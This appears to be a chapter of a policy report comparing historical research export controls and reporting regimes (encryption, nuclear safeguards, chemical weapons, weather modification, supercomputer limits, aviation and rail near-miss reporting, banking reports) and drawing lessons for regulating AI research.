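During the Cold War the US government treated cryptography, the science of keeping messages secret, as military technology. It listed encryption software among the weapons that needed a State Department licence for export. This caused few problems while the main users of codes were soldiers and diplomats. In the 1970s university researchers began to publish their own strong encryption methods, and by the 1990s banks, software companies and ordinary internet users needed them.

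Export controls caused trouble for researchers because officials interpreted "export" broadly. Putting a program on the internet counted as an export because it made the program available to foreigners, and explaining a program to a foreign student could count too. In one odd result, the State Department ruled in 1994 that anyone could export a textbook containing printed encryption programs, but that a disk with the same programs needed a licence.

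Daniel Bernstein was a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley when he wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. He wanted to publish it with a paper explaining the method. In 1992 he asked the State Department whether he needed a licence, and officials said he did. For a time the requirement seemed to cover the paper as well. He sued in 1995, arguing that computer code expresses ideas and that the government was making him ask permission to speak.

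US courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, meaning orders or licensing rules that block publication in advance rather than punish it afterwards. The government argued that it was regulating what the code did, because anyone could compile and run Snuffle, and strong encryption abroad would make it harder for American intelligence agencies to read foreign messages. In *Bernstein v. United States*, a federal trial judge sided with Bernstein in 1996, and did so again in 1997 after the government moved civilian encryption to the Commerce Department's export rules.

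A federal appeals court agreed by two votes to one in May 1999. The majority found that cryptographers use source code, the form of a program that people write and read, to exchange ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. It objected to three features of the licensing system:

- Officials had almost unlimited discretion to refuse.
- If they referred an application to the President, no deadline applied.
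- An applicant who lost could not take the decision to court.

The dissenting judge thought that most people use source code to control a computer, and that a rule regulating that use did not target speech. The disagreement never reached the Supreme Court. The appeals court withdrew its ruling so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before the rehearing. In 2000, another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the Constitution protects source code as speech, but it did not decide how much regulation that protection allows.

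Under the rule of January 2000, a person who published encryption source code free of charge no longer needed a licence. They only had to email the government a copy of the code, or its internet address, by the time of publication. This took a few minutes, whereas getting a licence had taken weeks or months, and the government still learned what code existed and where. In 2021 the Commerce Department dropped the email requirement for most published code, keeping it only for programs that use non-standard encryption methods.

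Bernstein's lawsuit was only one reason the United States loosened its export restrictions on encryption. American software companies were losing sales to foreign competitors that didn't face these restrictions, and members of Congress from both parties supported bills to loosen them. Strong encryption was also already available worldwide, so by 2000 the licence requirement was stopping little besides lawful American work. Volunteers had printed the source code of PGP, a popular email encryption program, as a book, exported the book legally and scanned the code back into a computer in Europe.

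If a law required a licence to publish an AI model or paper, the deadlines and appeals that the judges wanted would matter there too. A duty only to notify the government is much easier to defend, because nobody has to wait before publishing. It still forces people to give the government information, and Bernstein went back to court in 2002 to challenge the remaining rules. A judge dismissed the case in 2003 after government lawyers gave assurances that they would not enforce parts of those rules against his research.

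### When the information itself is dangerous

*United States v. Progressive* is a hard case for the view that scientific publication should never be restricted. In early 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, planned an article by Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had read public sources, toured weapons factories and asked questions, all without access to secret information. But under the Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapon design is secret as soon as anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it.

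The magazine sent Morland's article to the Department of Energy for fact-checking, and the government went to court to stop publication. Judge Robert Warren blocked it in March. He accepted that the order restricted free speech, but thought that wrongly allowing publication could contribute to nuclear war. The order lasted about six months. In September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter by another amateur, Charles Hansen, containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article in November.

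No higher court ruled on whether Warren was right. Unlike Bernstein's licence, his order came from a judge who had examined one article under a specific law and weighed a particular danger. It may therefore leave room for narrow limits on publishing material such as a recipe for a pathogen. The editors got into court because they had voluntarily shown the government their draft, so another editor with a similar article would have had good reason to print first.

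In the early 1980s, US officials worried that the Soviet Union was learning from American universities, and some agencies tried to restrict unclassified papers and conference talks. A National Academy of Sciences panel concluded in 1982 that universities were a minor source of the leaks and that openness did more for security than controls would. President Reagan largely adopted the panel's view in September 1985 in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which set the government's general rule on scientific openness.

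The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. It distinguishes fundamental research from proprietary research and industrial development, whose results companies or governments ordinarily keep to themselves. Under the directive, if the government wants to control the results of fundamental research that it funds, it should classify the work. Otherwise it should not restrict how scientists conduct or report the research, unless a statute provides for it. The directive is still in effect, and the export rules contain a similar exemption.

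A university scientist can thus apply a fairly clear test before starting work, which is whether it is classified and whether they intend to publish it. But NSDD-189 is an instruction to federal agencies, and a later president can override it. It also gives little protection to the scientists who build the largest AI models. A company that keeps its training methods secret is by definition doing proprietary research, so a duty to report those methods would not conflict with the directive.

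The July 2026 pathogen policy is harder to reconcile with it. The U.S. government may choose what it funds, and refusing to pay for an experiment is not the same as restricting it. But the government also wants universities to report privately funded work of the same kind every year, and its risk plans can include limits on how scientists share unclassified results.

Europe has had a similar argument over where fundamental research ends. In 2012 the Dutch government told Ron Fouchier, a virologist in Rotterdam, that he needed an export licence to send *Science* a paper on how bird flu could spread through the air between ferrets. European export rules exempt basic scientific research, but officials decided that his work had a practical aim and so did not qualify. Fouchier applied under protest and received the licence within days. A Dutch court backed the government in 2013, but an appeals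 court later set the ruling aside on procedural grounds, so the case did not clarify what the exemption covers.

### Intrusion software: a spyware rule that reached bug hunters

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among about forty countries to control exports of weapons and of civilian goods with military uses. Members agree on a common list, and each then writes it into its own law. In December 2013 they added intrusion software to the list so that exporters would need a licence. Journalists and researchers had found European companies selling spyware to governments that used it against dissidents.

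The text defined intrusion software, roughly, as software that avoids detection or defeats a computer's protections to take data or run outside instructions. The drafters controlled the systems for creating, delivering and operating such software, and the "technology" for developing it, a term that in export law includes technical information. They did not control the software itself because they knew that many people carry it unknowingly, for instance on an infected laptop.

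Security researchers work with that information. Someone who finds a flaw in a program often writes an exploit, a short piece of code that uses the flaw to break in, because the software company may not believe a report without one. Sending the exploit with an explanation to a company or colleague abroad, or to a foreign colleague in the same office, could be an export of controlled technology. The 2013 text applied based on the file's contents, regardless of the sender's purpose, although a spyware company and a researcher trying to get a flaw fixed may send the same file.

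The US Commerce Department proposed its version in May 2015. It would have required a licence for exports to every country except Canada, and the department's policy would have been to refuse exports of items that could use previously unknown flaws. Published information was exempt, but this didn't help much, because responsible researchers keep a flaw private until the company has repaired it. In effect, the proposal restricted researchers who privately warned a manufacturer more than those who published an exploit for anyone to use.

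The department received more than 260 comments, most of them critical. Google estimated that it might need thousands or tens of thousands of licences. Other commenters said that during some attacks, defenders in several countries exchange samples of malicious code within hours, much faster than any licensing office could answer. Some effects had already appeared in other countries. Hewlett-Packard withdrew from sponsoring a phone-hacking contest in Japan in 2015 because of the legal complications. A British student, Grant Willcox, left some of his exploits out of his published dissertation, partly because of the new control.

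The department withdrew its proposal and, in 2016, the United States went back to the other members to change the text itself. Its delegation included working security experts, who could explain how people handle flaws in practice. In December 2017 the members agreed to two exemptions from the control on technology:

- Vulnerability disclosure, which covers telling the people responsible for fixing a flaw about it, or analysing it with them.
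- Cyber incident response, which covers exchanging the information needed to deal with an attack.

They also narrowed the control on software to tools that command intrusion software, and exempted programs limited to installing updates with the owner's permission. Because the new exemptions depend on purpose and recipient, sending an exploit to a private buyer may require a licence even though sending it to the company that will fix the flaw does not. The United States finally adopted the control, with these changes and some of its own, in rules that took effect in March 2022.

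The original rule also did little to restrain the kind of company it was meant to control. The Italian government gave Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company whose sales had helped to prompt the rule, a broad licence to export to many countries. It revoked the licence in 2016, after leaked company emails had drawn attention to Hacking Team's customers. A large exporter with lawyers could get through the licensing system more easily than a student or a volunteer.

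### Repairs, and the research nobody counted

All three rules covered more research than intended because they used a technique or an object as a proxy for danger. Joining DNA, encrypting a message and writing an exploit were easy to name in a regulation, but most people who did these things were harmless. Each rule improved when it made a distinction that the first version lacked, such as one for harmless strains, published code or reports to someone who would fix the flaw. Researchers usually knew of the distinction before regulators did. The Wassenaar text improved soon after people who worked with exploits professionally joined the negotiations, and the participants in Gillum and colleagues' workshop wanted a similar role in writing pathogen rules.

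How long it took to fix the rules depended on who could change them. NIH began relaxing its own Guidelines in less than three years. The Wassenaar members, who decide by consensus, took four years. Bernstein waited more than seven years from his first letter to the State Department until the email rule. He could publish freely only after most of the software industry had come to want the same thing.

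The researchers in these cases also had strong allies. The biologists advised the agency that wrote the rules, and Google and Microsoft opposed the intrusion software proposal alongside independent researchers. A rule that burdens a few small laboratories may never attract such help, leaving historians no dispute to describe. Looking only at famous reversals probably makes bad rules seem easier to correct than they are.

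None of the histories gives a total for lost research. The Harvard team's trip to Britain is on record because it took place, and Willcox's missing exploits are on record because he mentioned them. The count of 40 paused projects is firmer, but some of those projects may resume, some may continue with private money, and others would have found nothing. The count also leaves out proposals that scientists decided not to write. Even when a field does well under a rule, as genetic engineering did after 1976, nobody can observe how it would have done without one.

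Bernstein stayed in cryptography. One of his later ciphers, which descends from the kind of work he had wanted to publish in 1992, now protects a large share of the world's web traffic. No one knows how many other students read the export rules in those years and chose a different subject.

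## Legal texts: what nuclear, chemical, weather and computing rules make researchers declare

A chemist who makes 90 grams of a nerve agent in a year for medical research does not have to declare it under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the chemist makes 110 grams, the laboratory needs government approval, must file annual declarations and must admit international inspectors. Most reporting rules set a threshold like this in their definitions, and where it is set usually matters more to researchers than the aims in the preamble.

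### Nuclear research that uses no nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Its inspectors used to concentrate on counting uranium and plutonium at sites governments had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they found that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme, and member countries began to look for what the counting missed. Research was one gap. According to the IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004), engineers can bring a centrifuge for enriching uranium to an advanced stage before any uranium goes into it.

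The IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997), usually called the Additional Protocol, is the template for agreements that fill this gap. Article 2 treats research differently depending on who is behind it:

| | Research that the state funds, authorises, controls or commissions | Other research |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | Converting and enriching nuclear material, making fuel, reactors, critical facilities (where scientists study chain reactions), reprocessing, and some waste processing | Only enrichment, reprocessing and some waste processing |
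| Place | Anywhere, including abroad | Inside the country |
| Duty | The state must declare it | The state must make "every reasonable effort" to declare it |

In both cases the state gives only a general description of the work and its location, and updates it by 15 May each year.

The lighter duty for private research came out of a dispute in 1996, which *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) traces through the committee's records. Germany objected that many independent bodies in industry and science did such research without having to register it with the state. Japan doubted that a government could vouch for what private firms told it. Egypt and Slovakia wanted to exclude research without nuclear material. Mexico later warned that the phrase "every reasonable effort" might create loopholes, but the chairman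 kept it on the understanding that it meant a very serious effort.

Article 18 excludes "theoretical or basic scientific research". It also excludes work on medical, agricultural and some industrial uses, on health and environmental effects, and on better maintenance. The protocol doesn't define basic research, and governments found the phrase hard to apply. The 2004 guidelines suggest asking two questions. If the research succeeds, will it have a direct application? And does that application relate to developing one of the listed nuclear processes? If both answers are yes, the state should declare the work. The guidelines' own examples show how this turns out:

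| Research | Declare? |
|---|---|
| Measuring reaction rates to develop a way of reprocessing spent fuel | Yes |
| Similar chemistry to recover a radioactive isotope for medicine | No |
| University software that simulates how reactor fuel burns up | Yes |
| Systems to remove heat when a reactor loses its coolant | Yes |
| Long-term health effects of low doses of radiation | No |
| A device for checking the pipes in a reactor's cooling loop | No |

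The protocol covers safety research on reactors because safety is part of designing one. It also covers simulations, whereas the 2026 US pathogen policy mostly exempts purely computational work. It does not exempt research that scientists intend to publish, so a project that qualifies as fundamental research under Reagan's directive may still need to be declared. A similar test would exempt little research inside AI companies, where most work on training methods is meant for a future model.

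### From a laboratory to Vienna

In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, collects the reports. Its bulletin for researchers, *U.S. Additional Protocol and Nuclear Fuel Cycle-related Research and Development Activities* (2008), names colleges and universities among those that must file. A project's details travel as follows:

1. By 31 January, the laboratory reports on the previous year. The eCFR's *Reporting requirements*, the current regulation, provides one form for government-linked research and another for private research in the three sensitive areas. The laboratory gives its coordinates, the buildings involved, the stage of the fuel cycle, how far the project has got, and a brief description of the work and its aim. If nothing has changed since the last report, a short notice is enough.
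2. BIS combines the reports into a national declaration, as its *Report Handbook for Locations* explains.
3. The government sends the declaration to the IAEA's safeguards department by 15 May.
4. IAEA staff compare it with other information, such as records of equipment purchases and environmental samples.
5. If something doesn't fit, they ask the government to explain. BIS can then require more information from the laboratory within 15 days.
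6. If the question remains open, IAEA inspectors may ask to visit, normally with at least 24 hours' notice. US officials escort them.

The IAEA cannot inspect research laboratories at will. The protocol forbids it to check declarations "mechanistically or systematically", and outside nuclear sites its inspectors may visit a declared laboratory only to resolve a question or an inconsistency. On nuclear sites they have freer access, sometimes with two hours' notice. A country may ask for managed access, which limits what inspectors see, to protect trade secrets or knowledge that would help a bomb maker. It may cover equipment, for example, as long as the inspectors can still establish that nobody is hiding nuclear work.

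Countries that already have nuclear weapons choose which parts of the protocol to accept, since the system exists mainly to detect new weapons programmes. An earlier version agreed by the UK government covered state-linked research only if it was for, with or otherwise relevant to a country without nuclear weapons. The UK did not have to declare a project with no such link, even if Germany had to declare an identical one.

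### A hundred grams of nerve agent

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, sorts dangerous chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 contains agents such as sarin and VX, which have few peaceful uses. Schedule 2 chemicals have some commercial uses, and Schedule 3 includes bulk industrial chemicals such as phosgene, which manufacturers use to make plastics.

A country may use Schedule 1 chemicals only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection against toxic chemicals, and may hold no more than one tonne in total. The treaty's *Regime for Schedule 1 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, ties the duties to the amount that a facility makes in a year:

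| Facility | Permitted purpose | Amount a year | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any laboratory | Research, medical or pharmaceutical | Less than 100 g | No declaration or inspection |
| Approved facilities | Research, medical or pharmaceutical | More than 100 g, up to 10 kg | Government approval, declarations and inspections |
| One approved facility | Protective | Up to 10 kg | As above |
| One "single small-scale facility" | All four | Within the national limit of one tonne | As above, with limits on the size of the equipment |

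A new facility that will cross the 100-gram line must send in a detailed technical description 180 days before it starts work, so a team that decides in January to scale up could not begin until July. Each autumn, the facility must also forecast what it will make the following year and why. A factory can usually base that forecast on its orders, but a research group may not know which compound it will need until it sees its next results.

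The 100-gram allowance does not cover protective work, so a laboratory cannot use it to make five grams of sarin to test a gas mask. Each country may have at most two facilities that make sarin for protective purposes. The drafters presumably worried that defence research could be used to hide a weapons programme.

The allowance also doesn't cover shipments abroad. Both governments must notify the treaty's secretariat 30 days before any amount of a Schedule 1 chemical moves between their countries. This was awkward for diagnostic laboratories that use tiny quantities of saxitoxin, a shellfish poison. The treaty's members later allowed medical and diagnostic shipments of up to 5 milligrams of the toxin to leave as soon as the governments give notice.

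A hundred grams can still be deadly, since about 10 milligrams of VX on the skin can kill an adult. But the treaty is aimed mainly at military stocks, which run to tonnes, and a laboratory making grams cannot secretly build up a stock that size. A quantity limit makes much less sense for a virus because it reproduces itself.

For the other schedules, a site must declare its activity at one level and becomes open to routine inspection at a higher one. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Regime for Schedule 2 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals* gives the levels for Schedule 2, and FAS, the Federation of American Scientists, reproduces those for Schedule 3:

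| Chemical | Declare above | Inspection possible above |
|---|---|---|
| BZ, an incapacitating agent (Schedule 2) | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Other toxic chemicals in Schedule 2 | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Ingredients for weapons in Schedule 2 | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 chemicals | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

Few university laboratories come near these amounts. Even for a factory, the early duties are mostly paperwork. If inspectors come to a Schedule 2 site, they give at least 48 hours' notice, stay no more than 96 hours unless both sides agree to extend the visit, and make at most two routine visits a year.

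### Changing the weather: ten days' notice and no permission

Congress passed the Weather Modification Reporting Act in December 1971, when cloud seeding (releasing particles into clouds to bring rain or snow) was common in the American West. Anyone who tries to change the weather must tell the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) at least ten days beforehand and report again afterwards. According to NOAA's *Weather Modification Project Reports*, the agency posts the reports online, and anyone who fails to file can be fined up to $10,000. The Act gives NOAA no power to refuse a project, although some states require a permit.

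The Act covers any activity meant to produce artificial changes in the atmosphere, so the operator of a power station whose smoke happens to alter local rainfall does not have to report it. A scientist who releases even a little silver iodide into a cloud as an experiment must file a report, because the Act sets no minimum quantity and has no general exemption for research. Experiments in an indoor cloud chamber seem to fall outside the definition, since nobody intends them to change the atmosphere. The regulations exempt religious ceremonies meant to bring rain and some purely local measures, such as fans that protect crops from frost.

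Filing is fairly easy. *Initial report* (2011), in the Code of Federal Regulations, lets NOAA waive some later reports after it has received the initial notice, if scientists generally accept the equipment and methods. NOAA can also treat a late notice as on time when the delay was beyond the researcher's control. Interim reports mainly record days of activity, hours of operation and the amount of each substance released (Code of Federal Regulations, 2010). Those figures show how much seeding took place, but not whether it worked.

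Most reports have come from routine cloud-seeding projects. A more contentious case is Make Sunsets, a start-up founded in 2022 that releases balloons filled with sulphur dioxide to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. The regulations already cover releases of gases or particles that change how the atmosphere exchanges sunlight, but in 2024 NOAA asked for comments on a petition to expand and clarify the rules for private projects of this kind. In April 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency demanded that Make Sunsets explain its launches and where it got its sulphur dioxide, although the company had filed reports with NOAA.

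In July 2025, after deadly floods in Texas, many people blamed a company that had seeded clouds in the region two days before. Meteorologists said seeding could not have produced so much rain. The federal Act gives opponents of an experiment ten days' warning but no official to object to, which may be one reason some of them turned to state legislatures. Florida had banned weather modification a few weeks before the floods, so the duty to notify is now irrelevant to researchers there.

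### Fast computers: a number that kept moving

During the 1990s the US government restricted exports of powerful computers, which a foreign military could use to design weapons or break codes. It measured their speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The formula started with the most arithmetic a processor could do if it never had to wait for data, and gave less weight to calculations with shorter numbers and to additional processors. A manufacturer could calculate the figure from the design without running the machine.

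| Year announced or introduced | Limit (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The 1991 and 1994 figures are the official definition of a supercomputer. The figures from 1996 onward are the thresholds above which civilian buyers in countries such as China, India and Russia needed a US licence. Military buyers there faced lower limits until August 2000.

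Between 1996 and 2002 the limit doubled about every fifteen months, because ordinary computers kept reaching it. In 1999 Apple advertised the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer, as so fast that the US government classed it as a weapon. In 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with a different measure.

Congress had meanwhile required exporters, from 1998, to give ten days' notice before sending one of these countries a computer of more than 2,000 MTOPS. If any of several agencies objected, the exporter then needed a licence. The President could raise the notification level, but only 180 days after telling Congress. During that wait, companies still had to file notices for computers that the President had already decided were too ordinary to need them. Congress later cut the wait to 60 days.

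Like training compute, MTOPS was a rough proxy for danger, and companies could calculate it in advance. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects that compute thresholds will also need to rise over time so that they still cover only a few of the largest systems.

But MTOPS measured the speed of a machine, while training compute measures the total work that goes into one model. A buyer could get around the export limit by linking slower computers that needed no licence, but linking chips doesn't reduce the number of operations in a training run. The two limits also affect different people, since nobody will cross the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations by buying an ordinary desktop. A single Nvidia A100 chip would have exceeded the 2002 export limit about 800 times over, even with the formula's discount for shorter numbers, but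 it would need about a thousand years to reach the EU threshold on its own.

A fixed computing threshold for AI reporting will apply to more people as computing gets cheaper. If a run of 10²⁵ operations costs $32 million today and the price of computing halves every two years, the same run will cost $1 million in ten years, which a well-funded university laboratory might be able to afford.

Raising the threshold, as the government did with computers, is riskier with AI. The government gave up fairly little by raising it in the 1990s, since limiting machines that anyone could buy elsewhere had little effect. Because AI algorithms keep improving, a higher threshold might spare university researchers but also miss models that officials need to know about. Belfield acknowledges that compute-based proposals would be much less attractive if algorithms improved significantly or developers learned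 to spread training across many places.

### Inspectors with a desk on site

Some US regulators station staff at the companies they supervise. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has posted resident inspectors to power plants since the late 1970s, usually at least two to a site. Its long-standing rules require the owner to give them a rent-free office and immediate access wherever regular employees can go, subject to the normal security and radiation checks. Employees must not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming. An executive order of May 2025 told the NRC to rewrite its regulations, including those on reactor oversight, so these details may change.

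Research reactors, many of them at universities, are regulated more lightly. Inspectors visit them from time to time, and the Atomic Energy Act requires the NRC to impose only the minimum regulation that its duties allow, so that a wide variety of research can go on. Operators can run many new tests and experiments without asking the NRC first or applying for another licence, if a written evaluation shows that the work stays within set safety criteria. They send the NRC a summary at least every two years.

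Federal examiners have long worked full time in the largest American banks. The law allows them to question a bank's officers under oath and examine all of its affairs, including board papers, loan files and the models it uses to estimate risk.

Both groups see information that competitors would like to have. A federal employee who unlawfully reveals a trade secret can go to prison for up to a year and lose their job. Beyond that, the arrangements differ:

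- The NRC publishes most of its inspection reports on plant safety. A company that wants to keep a document confidential has to explain why it should be.
- Bank examination reports are confidential from the start, and a bank may not publish its own without permission. It can also show examiners legally privileged documents without losing the privilege against others in court.

Secrecy in the arrangement for banks makes it less risky for a company to be frank, but outside researchers learn almost nothing. If governments placed inspectors in AI companies under the same secrecy, training methods would be well protected, but academics and rival safety teams would have to discover the same problems for themselves. They would learn more under the nuclear approach, though a company might then be more careful about what it wrote down.

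Anderson-Samways and colleagues rank the Federal Reserve, which supervises many large banks, and the NRC among the agencies most worth studying for AI. But the NRC was at the 48th percentile for fines against large companies, compared with the 86th for the Federal Reserve. The NRC may score lower because its on-site inspectors persuade plants to fix problems before it needs to fine them, or because it is reluctant to punish, but the scores don't show which.

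### Who complies, and at what cost

Nobody can tell from reading a rule whether people follow it. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a football-sized cavity into the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. Resident NRC inspectors had offices at the plant and the authority to inspect it. The company later accepted that its employees had misled the NRC about the lid's condition.

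Honest declarations can be incomplete too. The IAEA tells governments to write "Nothing to Declare" when they have no research to report. A country that writes this may have no such research, or its officials may never have asked the universities.

Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, compared seven US security regimes in industries that included nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They found that companies adopted security measures less consistently when the requirements, checks, enforcement or overseeing body was weak. The legal text usually sets out the requirements and penalties but seldom shows whether the agency has enough skilled staff to apply them.

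The burden on researchers is equally hard to work out from the wording. A scientist could write the "brief description" on the US nuclear form in an hour, but first someone at the university has to find every project in engineering and chemistry that might qualify and decide which ones count as basic research. Ten days' notice is a small burden for a cloud-seeding programme that runs all winter, but a more serious obstacle for a scientist who wants to study next week's storm and hasn't already notified NOAA for the whole season.

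## Operating records: who reports, how much, and what is learned

Pilots, air traffic controllers and other American aviation staff voluntarily send NASA about 100,000 reports a year about things that went wrong. A British scheme for nanomaterials, also voluntary, received about a dozen submissions in two years. Someone reading the texts of the two schemes would not have expected such a large difference.

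| System | Who files | Volume |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation Safety Reporting System, US | Anyone in aviation, voluntarily | 106,087 reports in 2023 |
| Confidential Close Call Reporting System, US railways | Staff of railways that have joined, voluntarily | More than 17,500 reports in its database by September 2022 |
| Suspicious activity reports, US | Banks and other financial firms, by law | 4.8 million in fiscal year 2025 |
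| Adverse event reports on medicines, US | Drug companies by law, doctors and patients voluntarily | About 2 million a year |
| Nanomaterials scheme, UK | Companies and researchers, voluntarily | About a dozen submissions, 2006 to 2008 |
| Nanomaterials register, France | Anyone who makes, imports or distributes 100 grams or more a year, by law | About 3,400 declarations in 2013, its first year |

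### Aviation: a regulator that gave the reports away

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that another airline's crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline told its own pilots but had no way to warn pilots at other airlines.

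The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme in May 1975. Within a year it had asked NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to run a replacement, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The FAA had recognised that its own enforcement role would discourage people from reporting, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA. The FAA still helps pay for the ASRS and gives up some of its power to punish those who use it.

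NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* sets out the terms of this safe harbour. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime or accident, if the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years, and if the pilot reported to NASA within ten days. A report then goes through these steps:

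1. The pilot fills in a form online or on paper. The name and contact details go on a separate strip at the top.
2. Two analysts read it within five working days. They are experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics.
3. If it describes a continuing hazard, NASA sends an alert, without names, to whoever can fix the problem.
4. NASA combines reports from different people about the same event into one record. An analyst may phone the pilot to clear up a detail.
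5. NASA returns the strip to the pilot as proof of filing, removes anything else that could identify people, and destroys the original.
6. The reports that analysts choose for full study go into a public database.

One alert in 2023 concerned confusing taxiway markings, signs and charts at Los Angeles International Airport. The airport replied that the area met official standards, but it agreed that a painted X on closed pavement could be hard to see in bad weather. It said it would enlarge the X and move it nearer the runway. An inspector checking for compliance would have passed the markings, and NASA could not have ordered the change because it has no authority over airports or airlines.

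By April 2026 the system had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued about 8,150 alerts, roughly one for every 280 reports. The other reports are useful mainly in bulk. For example, reports to ASRS contributed to the 1981 rule against unnecessary conversation in the cockpit during critical parts of a flight, and outsiders have searched the public database more than 420,000 times since 2006. NASA concedes that no one can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

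Pilots for airlines and air taxis filed 53% of the reports in February 2026, and mechanics only 3%. The safe harbour can't fully explain the gap, since mechanics also hold certificates that the FAA can suspend. Some airlines run their own reporting programmes and forward the reports to NASA, which may raise the numbers for the groups those programmes cover.

The system depends on NASA keeping names secret, and NASA says nobody's identity has ever leaked from it. Confidentiality is harder to keep among a handful of frontier AI developers than in aviation, which has hundreds of thousands of workers and where many crews could have had the same near miss.

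### Railways: why the copy did not spread

The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) began piloting a similar system in 2007. Workers report close calls, the railways' term for near misses, to NASA, which removes the names. A team from the railway's management, its unions and the FRA then looks for the cause and recommends a fix. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit *Better Communication of Safety Information Could Improve the Close Call System* (2022) found that 23 of nearly 800 railways had joined by August 2022. Those railways employed about 23% of the eligible workers and included none of the largest freight railways.

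GAO asked 14 railways outside the system why they stayed out:

- Ten said they already had a reporting system of their own.
- Six disliked the limits on discipline, and half of these feared that workers would report incidents just to escape punishment.
- Five thought the information arrived too slowly.
- Five doubted that the system was really confidential, including a small railway with so few employees that colleagues might guess who had filed.

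The complaint about speed has some basis. NASA holds each report for at least 30 days so that managers cannot easily connect it with a particular shift, and processing can take up to 90 days (Multer, Safar and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluating Processes, Outcomes, and Sustainability for FRA's Confidential Close Call Reporting System*). If analysts see an urgent danger, they phone the railway within about five days. The duplication is also real, but a company's internal hotline doesn't warn other companies, and the same failure preceded the crash of Flight 514.

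The dispute over discipline was probably the main reason the system did not spread. Pilots mainly need protection from the FAA, so that one agency could create a safe harbour for all of them by promising not to punish them. Train drivers also need protection from their employers, who can suspend or sack them, so each railway has to sign an agreement with its unions and the FRA, and any railway can refuse. AI laboratories would have the same difficulty, because a government's promise not to fine engineers would not stop their company from dismissing them.

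After a Norfolk Southern train carrying toxic chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, in February 2023, the largest freight railways promised to join the federal close-call reporting system, but they wanted changes to it. According to Fortune (2024), their trade association argued that the aviation system allows discipline for anyone who reports the same violation twice in five years. The FAA's condition is narrower. It depends on whether the FAA has found a violation in an earlier enforcement case, and a pilot may file any number of reports without losing protection.

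Talks on terms for the whole industry failed, and the FRA ended the working group in March 2025. According to the train drivers' union BLET, 30 short-line and passenger railways were members at that point. Two of the big companies, BNSF and Norfolk Southern, had tried the system with some of their staff. BNSF's trial with its dispatchers ended in September 2025 when the parties could not agree on terms, while Norfolk Southern's was extended to August 2026 (ATDA, *C3RS pilot program to end at BNSF, but continue at NS*, 2025, a notice by the dispatchers' union).

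Reports often lack detail. One consisted of the words "I was speeding". NASA told GAO that 73% of reports in the previous year had needed a follow-up call and that 60% of those calls succeeded, so nearly three in ten reports went forward without details that an analyst had wanted. Train crews can be hard to reach because they must switch off their phones at work and the call comes from an unknown number. One small railway had received only one report in about three years, which is not enough to reveal a pattern.

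An FRA analysis found that accidents per million train miles fell by about 20% at the system's member railways, compared with 3% at other railways, according to CBS News' *Railroad companies fail to join safety program after toxic Ohio derailment*. Multer and colleagues, who evaluated the system for the FRA, found lower accident rates at member railways in some cases but not consistently over time, and could not separate the effect of the reports from that of other safety measures. The railways that volunteered may also have been more careful to begin with.

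The evidence that companies acted on the reports is better. Multer and colleagues sorted 232 corrective actions that railways had recorded. About 44% were administrative, such as written notices or changes to procedures, and 27% were signs and other visual cues. Only 16% changed the equipment or the track. Administrative fixes are cheap and quick, and the employees on the review teams seldom control a budget for anything larger.

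### Banking: 4.8 million suspicions a year

A US bank that suspects a crime in a transaction of $5,000 or more must normally report it within 30 days, and it may not tell the customer. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury, keeps the reports in a database that investigators across the country can search. Financial firms filed 4.3 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2022 and 4.8 million in 2025, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

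FinCEN does not publish the share of these reports that investigators use, and the available measures give very different impressions:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Searches of FinCEN's data in fiscal year 2025 | 63.9 million |
| Active FBI investigations of complex financial crime linked to a suspicious activity or cash report | 38.8% |
| The same for international terrorism | 15.1% |
| Tax agency (IRS) criminal investigations that began with any report to FinCEN | 11.7% |
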